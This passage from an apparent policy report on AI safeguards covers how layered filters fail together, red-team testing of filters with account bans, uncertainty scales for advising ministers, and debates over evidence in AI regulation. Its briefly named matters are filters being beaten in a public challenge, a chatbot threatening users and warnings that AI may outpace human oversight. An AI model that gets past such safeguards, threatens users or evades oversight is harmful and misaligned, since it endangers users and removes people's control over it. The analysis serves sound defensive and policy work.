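A third safeguard with the same 10% miss rate would cut the combined miss rate to 0.1% if all failures were independent. If it had the same weakness as the first two, the combined rate would fall only from 5.3% to about 5.0%. In that case, a developer would do better to fix the shared weakness than to add another safeguard.

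To measure the overlap, a developer can collect attacks that work on the unprotected model and run each one against each safeguard separately. It must record the result for each attack, because two overall miss rates of 10% are compatible with any row of the table. If failures are independent, about 10% of the attacks that beat the first safeguard will also beat the second. In the example with a half-shared weakness, 53% will. With 1,000 attacks, about 10 would get past both safeguards in the first case and about 53 in the second, a difference that chance is very unlikely to explain. Ordinary records often lack these results, because once one filter blocks a request, it may never reach the next one.

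A fixed list will still miss weaknesses that attackers find by experimenting, so a red team should also attack the safeguards together. Clymer and colleagues suggest a way to do this for filters and account bans. Testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them whenever they would have been banned and adds the time needed to replace the account to their score. This rewards testers for finding attacks that get past the filter without triggering a ban, which separate tests of each safeguard would probably miss.

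## How to report uncertain effectiveness to decision-makers

Ministers and company boards seldom read a whole safety case or risk model. They get a page of advice, or perhaps a sentence, and it has to state separately how large a measure's effect is, how likely the harm is, and how good the evidence is.

In forecasts that Williams and colleagues collected in 2025, the median expert put the yearly likelihood of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25%, assuming widespread AI help with making viruses. With safeguards and DNA screening, the figure fell to 0.4%, an effect of 68%. The evidence for both figures is weak, because they are opinions about events nobody has observed. Officials who hear only that these measures cut the risk by two-thirds may assume that somebody has measured the reduction, while those who hear only that the evidence is weak may assume that the measures do little.

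Medicine's GRADE system separates the size of an effect from the certainty of the evidence, but it has no terms for the chance of a one-off event. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have had to develop such terms.

### Scales for likelihood and confidence

In 2010, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gave its authors a guidance note by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues with common rules for describing uncertainty. The note assigns a range of probabilities to each term for likelihood. American intelligence agencies have a similar list in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015), or ICD 203.

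| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (IPCC), almost certain (ICD 203) | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not (IPCC), roughly even chance (ICD 203) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely (IPCC), almost no chance (ICD 203) | 0–1% | 1–5% |

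The same word can mean different things on the two scales. An American intelligence analyst using ICD 203 would call an event with a 60% chance "likely", while a climate scientist using the IPCC's scale would call it "about as likely as not". The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", whereas the ranges in ICD 203 meet only at their edges.

Neither the IPCC's nor ICD 203's scale of probability terms suits rare catastrophes. A yearly risk of 0.3%, the experts' starting figure for a large human-caused epidemic, is in the IPCC's lowest category and below the bottom of ICD 203's scale. If a safeguard halved this risk, the term for it would stay the same, so advisers need to give the number.

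The IPCC has a separate scale for confidence. Authors judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and whether agreement is low, medium or high. They combine the two judgements into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. These levels are not probabilities. Under the IPCC's guidance, authors should report low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern, and should explain why they are reporting them.

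This method would be useful for AI safety measures because the level of expert agreement about a measure often doesn't match the strength of the evidence. In the 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues, between 70% and 91% of experts agreed that incident reporting would reduce each risk, but nobody has measured its effect. Fairly high agreement with limited evidence hardly justifies more than medium confidence. According to the guidance, groups also tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, which is a reason not to let agreement make up for missing evidence.

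The US intelligence directive ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The IPCC allows it. In its 2013 report, it concluded with medium confidence that 1983 to 2012 was likely the warmest 30-year period in the Northern Hemisphere for 1,400 years. The American rule seems safer, because a busy reader may take "medium confidence" as a correction to "likely".

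### How readers take these statements

The case for giving probability words fixed meanings goes back to a misunderstanding in 1951. American intelligence analysts had reported that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a senior State Department official asked him what this meant. Kent said the chance of an attack was about 65%, which startled the official, who had assumed it was much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

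Readers can misinterpret terms such as "very likely" even when a published scale defines them. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por gave 223 people sentences from IPCC reports and asked which probabilities the authors had in mind. The answers differed significantly from the official meanings, even among people who could consult the scale.

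*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu and colleagues, 2014) extended the experiment to more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. People consistently took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, reading "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely. Their answers came closer to the official meanings when the numerical range appeared beside the words.

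Readers interpret probability terms more accurately when the numerical range is printed in brackets after each term. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the ICD 203 terms on 924 people. Some saw the range in brackets, some could click to open the full table, some could hover over a term to see its range, and the rest had no guide. With the range in brackets, answers matched the standard 66% of the time, compared with 32% without a guide. Neither the table nor the hover text helped much, so a glossary at the front of a long report is unlikely to help. Even with brackets, about a third of the answers were wrong.

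Advisers may worry that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question, with 5,780 people in total, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but it made them trust the numbers and their source only slightly less. Most of this drop came from verbal statements, such as saying that the true figure could be higher or lower, while numerical ranges reduced trust very little.

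This is encouraging, but readers may be less patient with an effect of "10% to 60%" than with the uncertainty in an official statistic. Most of these participants were also members of the public, and policymakers may react differently.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, ran survey experiments with national security professionals. Participants were less willing to support risky actions, and more interested in gathering further information, when probabilities were given as numbers rather than vague words. This ran against a common fear that exact probabilities would make decision-makers rash. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers increased overconfidence, especially among the least accurate.

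In *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* (2017), Bosetti, Weber and colleagues asked policymakers and negotiators at the 2015 Paris climate summit to forecast global warming by 2100, showed them a summary of climate models' predictions, and then asked them to revise their forecasts. The participants gave the models less weight than their own earlier beliefs. They moved further towards the models' predictions if they saw the individual models' results as well as the overall range. A group of business students moved closer to the models than the policymakers did, and the format made no difference to how far the students moved.

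An adviser on AI could try the same approach and show a minister the separate results behind a range: the automated test, the human attackers and the expert forecasts. No well-known experiment has tested this approach on AI safeguards, so we don't know whether it would work. The difference between the negotiators and the students is a good reason to run such an experiment with officials.

### What recent AI assessments tell governments

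The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence in ordinary words, without a fixed scale like the IPCC's. It concludes that evidence on risk management in real use "remains limited", which describes the quality of the evidence but leaves readers to guess how limited it is. The report handles disagreement between experts better. For example, it notes that some experts find loss of control of AI implausible while others take the risk seriously, and it links this to what they expect future systems to be able to do.

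According to its public summary, the July 2026 report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has one central warning, that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The summary gives no probability, level of confidence or account of who disagrees. A minister who reads only the summary can't tell whether the panel measured the gap, inferred it from trends or reached a judgement in discussion.

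*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) states its uncertainty more openly. In the letter, dated 29 November 2026, the UK institute's director and research director begin their main warning with "we believe, though remain highly uncertain". They warn that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

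The warning is honest but hard to use. "Could" fits a probability of 2% or 80%. "Highly uncertain" may mean that the chance is near 50%, that the institute can't estimate it, or that the evidence is poor. "On the current course" gives no date by which anyone could check the warning.

Another sentence in the letter is much clearer about the evidence. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute as finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This means only that nobody has shown that the techniques will work, though a hurried reader might take it to mean that they will fail.

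According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the institute is concerned because AI systems are taking over more of the work of building AI, which could speed up development while people's ability to monitor it weakens. Faisal reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares, and that Anthropic said AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures are evidence that companies are automating their research, but neither measures whether oversight is getting weaker.

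Others soon dropped the institute's doubts when reporting its findings. Burnham repeated the words "highly uncertain" to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. His office's press release that day, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), left them out and quoted him as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". Two days later, the headline of Faisal's article stated that AI *is* outpacing human oversight, although the institute had written only that it could.

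A warning with numbers might have survived better, because a figure is harder to drop than an adverb. It could have read (with invented figures): "We think it likely (55–80%) that by the end of 2028 leading companies will use AI systems whose work their staff cannot reliably check. Our confidence is low, because we rely on company figures and on tests that models may recognise as tests." Anyone could check the first sentence in 2029, and the prime minister could use the second to decide which evidence to ask for.

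The institute may have had no sound basis for a probability, in which case giving one would have been false precision. The IPCC's guidance lets authors in such cases report their confidence in a finding without attaching a likelihood. But an adviser who cannot give a probability should say so. Otherwise readers will supply their own, as the State Department official did in 1951.

### How much proof should come before action

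Governments may have to decide before good evidence exists. Acting early may impose a costly rule that does nothing, but the UN panel warns that if they wait, clear evidence may arrive too late to use. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the evidence dilemma.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before regulating makes the evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to release it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents could be used against them in court. Without a legal duty to keep records, the evidence regulators are waiting for may never exist.

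The evidence is also lopsided, because researchers find it easier to study a model's openly offensive remarks than its subtler biases, and familiar harms than new ones. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Those successes reassured engineers, although nine successes in a row are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay rules they expected would cost them money. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with such a campaign, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

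Their remedy distinguishes two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register a model or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing knowledge at little cost. They list 15 aims for process rules, including outside risk assessments, reports on how people use a model, and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union's law fully covered nine of the 15 in February 2025, and Britain had achieved one, by setting up its AI institute.

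The case for putting evidence first is stronger than the comparison with tobacco suggests. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) want a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy, meaning rules that are costly or hard to reverse. They do not ask governments to wait for proof before doing anything, and they also call for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring.

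In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor explain why probabilities used in policy should meet a high standard. A probability can earn trust from a record of similar events, as an insurer's estimates do, from a well-tested theory, or from the forecaster's success with similar questions. They argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have none of these and so rest only on personal belief. People may hold such beliefs, but a democratic government that restricts its citizens owes them reasons they can examine and reasonably accept. This matters most when the restrictions fall heavily on one group, such as people who develop or use open-weight models.

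Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restrictions can increase danger. If only a few licensed companies may build powerful models, fewer outsiders can study the models, and society depends more heavily on those companies' security. They prefer measures that make society more resilient and would be worthwhile even if the feared catastrophe turned out to be very unlikely.

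Medicine supports part of this argument. The reasoning behind the drugs for irregular heartbeats seemed sound until trials found that the drugs increased deaths. A mistaken safety law could be harder to withdraw than a drug, since companies, auditors and officials would have built their work around it.

Casper and colleagues' history does not refute these points, because they chose cases in which the danger proved real. A fair test would also include false alarms. They also point out that the article by Bommasani and colleagues did not disclose company ties held by five of its 17 authors. Those ties are a good reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

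However, if a government rejects a cheap measure against a very large loss because nobody can estimate the risk, it is acting as though the risk were small. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about probabilities apply to that assumption too.

The two camps disagree less about policy than their titles suggest. Both favour incident reporting, and both oppose hasty bans or at least accept arguments for delaying them. They mainly disagree about measures in between, such as compulsory outside assessments, which produce evidence but may be expensive and delay a release. Process rules are not always informative, either. Casper and colleagues include labels on AI-made content among their 15 aims, although labels mainly help investigators trace where the content came from. Incident counts are also hard to interpret.

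### What evidence reaches regulators

People who ask for evidence also may not supply it themselves. When American agencies plan a rule or request information, anyone can send written comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 such requests about AI and counted the sources each one cited.

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Comments of the same length from governments, civil society groups, trade associations and universities cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues think this conflicts with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy, and they describe those calls as a potential delaying tactic.

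That goes somewhat beyond the study's results. Its business category covers companies in general, so it doesn't show whether the firms that ask for more evidence are the ones that cite little. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited laws more than three times as often as the businesses themselves, so companies may leave some of the citing to them. A count of sources also doesn't measure whether the sources are accurate or relevant. The study weakens the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence in public comments, though companies have other ways to influence policy, such as lobbying.

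The study covers what people send to regulators, and it is much harder to find out what regulators use. Tran and colleagues cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. When agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of cases.

Regulators also receive much of the research as preprints, which researchers release before a journal has reviewed them. Preprints made up 41.9% of the citations to research articles. This is understandable in a field that moves so fast, and a preprint may be excellent. But officials need to know whether they are reading a preprint, a trial or a company's blog post, and how old it is, because it may describe last year's model.

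### How large an effect is large enough

A decision-maker often doesn't need to know a measure's exact effect, only whether it is large enough to justify the cost. Suppose that a certain kind of AI-enabled attack has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cause a loss of £10 billion. A safety measure against it costs £20 million a year. With $C$ for the yearly cost, $p$ for the yearly chance of the attack and $L$ for the loss, the measure breaks even if it reduces the risk by

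$$r^* = \frac{C}{p \times L} = \frac{\text{£20 million}}{0.01 \times \text{£10 billion}} = 20\%$$

The average yearly loss without the measure is £100 million, so a 20% reduction saves £20 million. The measure's cost should include side effects, such as the harm from refusing legitimate requests.

Now suppose that studies suggest a reduction of 10% to 60%. At the lower end the measure loses £10 million a year, and at the upper end it gains £40 million. If an adviser reported only the midpoint, 35%, decision-makers wouldn't know that the measure could lose money. Nor could they tell that most of the range is above the break-even point if the adviser said only that the effect is uncertain.

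The result depends even more on the 1%, which for a rare attack is usually a matter of judgement.

| Yearly chance of the attack | Reduction needed to break even | Yearly result if the measure cuts the risk by 10% | Yearly result if it cuts the risk by 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 67% | −£17 million | −£2 million |
| 1% | 20% | −£10 million | +£40 million |
| 3% | 6.7% | +£10 million | +£160 million |

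If the chance of disaster is 0.3%, the measure costs more than it saves anywhere in the range of estimated effectiveness, and if the chance is 3%, it always saves more than it costs. Two officials who agree about the studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about the chance of disaster. A government may also reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster, as people do when they buy insurance, and a smaller reduction in risk would then justify the measure.

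The government can use the same figures to decide whether to wait for better evidence. Assume that the chance of an attack is 1% and that every effect between 10% and 60% is equally plausible. The measure then gains £15 million a year on average. There is a one-in-five chance that its effect is below 20%, in which case it loses an average of £5 million a year. A perfect study would let the government avoid that loss, so it is worth £1 million for each year the measure would run (0.2 × £5 million). Waiting a year for the study would cost £15 million on average. The government should start the measure now, pay for the study if it costs less than it is worth, and drop the measure if its effect turns out to be below 20%.

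Waiting can be the better choice for a less promising measure. If the plausible range were 5% to 35%, the average effect would be 20%, so on average the measure would only break even and a year's delay would cost nothing. A perfect study, meanwhile, would be worth £3.75 million a year. The case for waiting is stronger if the measure would be hard to reverse. So neither side in the dispute over standards of proof can be right about every measure.

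The most useful study depends on why the range is so wide. Suppose the measure is a filter, the 60% estimate comes from tests in which attackers had only one model, and the 10% estimate assumes that most people the filter blocks will switch to another model. More red-teaming of the filter would hardly narrow the range. Researchers should instead run a trial in which people attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, some with a filtered model and others with an unfiltered one, and all are free to use other tools.

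The advice to the minister could then be quite short:

> The measure costs £20 million a year. Our experts judge the yearly chance of an attack to be 1%. If they are right, the measure must lower that chance to 0.8% or less to pay for itself. Studies suggest it would lower the chance to between 0.4% and 0.9%, so it would probably pay for itself, but it might not. If the chance without the measure is nearer 0.3%, the measure would not pay for itself. We would learn most about its effect from a trial of whether blocked users switch to other models.

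### Rewriting an overconfident sentence

Decision-makers often read sentences like "The filter blocks 95% of attacks." This one could describe the filter Anthropic tested in 2025, and the number is correct. But they can't tell from it who ran the test, when, or against which attacks, and they may assume that 95% of real attackers will fail.

The sentence also needs a range. The filter let through 4.4% of 10,000 generated attacks. If those attacks were independent, the 95% confidence interval is 4.0% to 4.8%. This is narrow because the list was long, but it allows only for chance in one automated test and not for people who invent new attacks. A sound version has to mention both:

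> In Anthropic's automated tests in early 2025, the filter cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4% (95% confidence interval 4.0% to 4.8%). But people got past it within a week in a public challenge that February, and nobody has measured how much real misuse it prevents.
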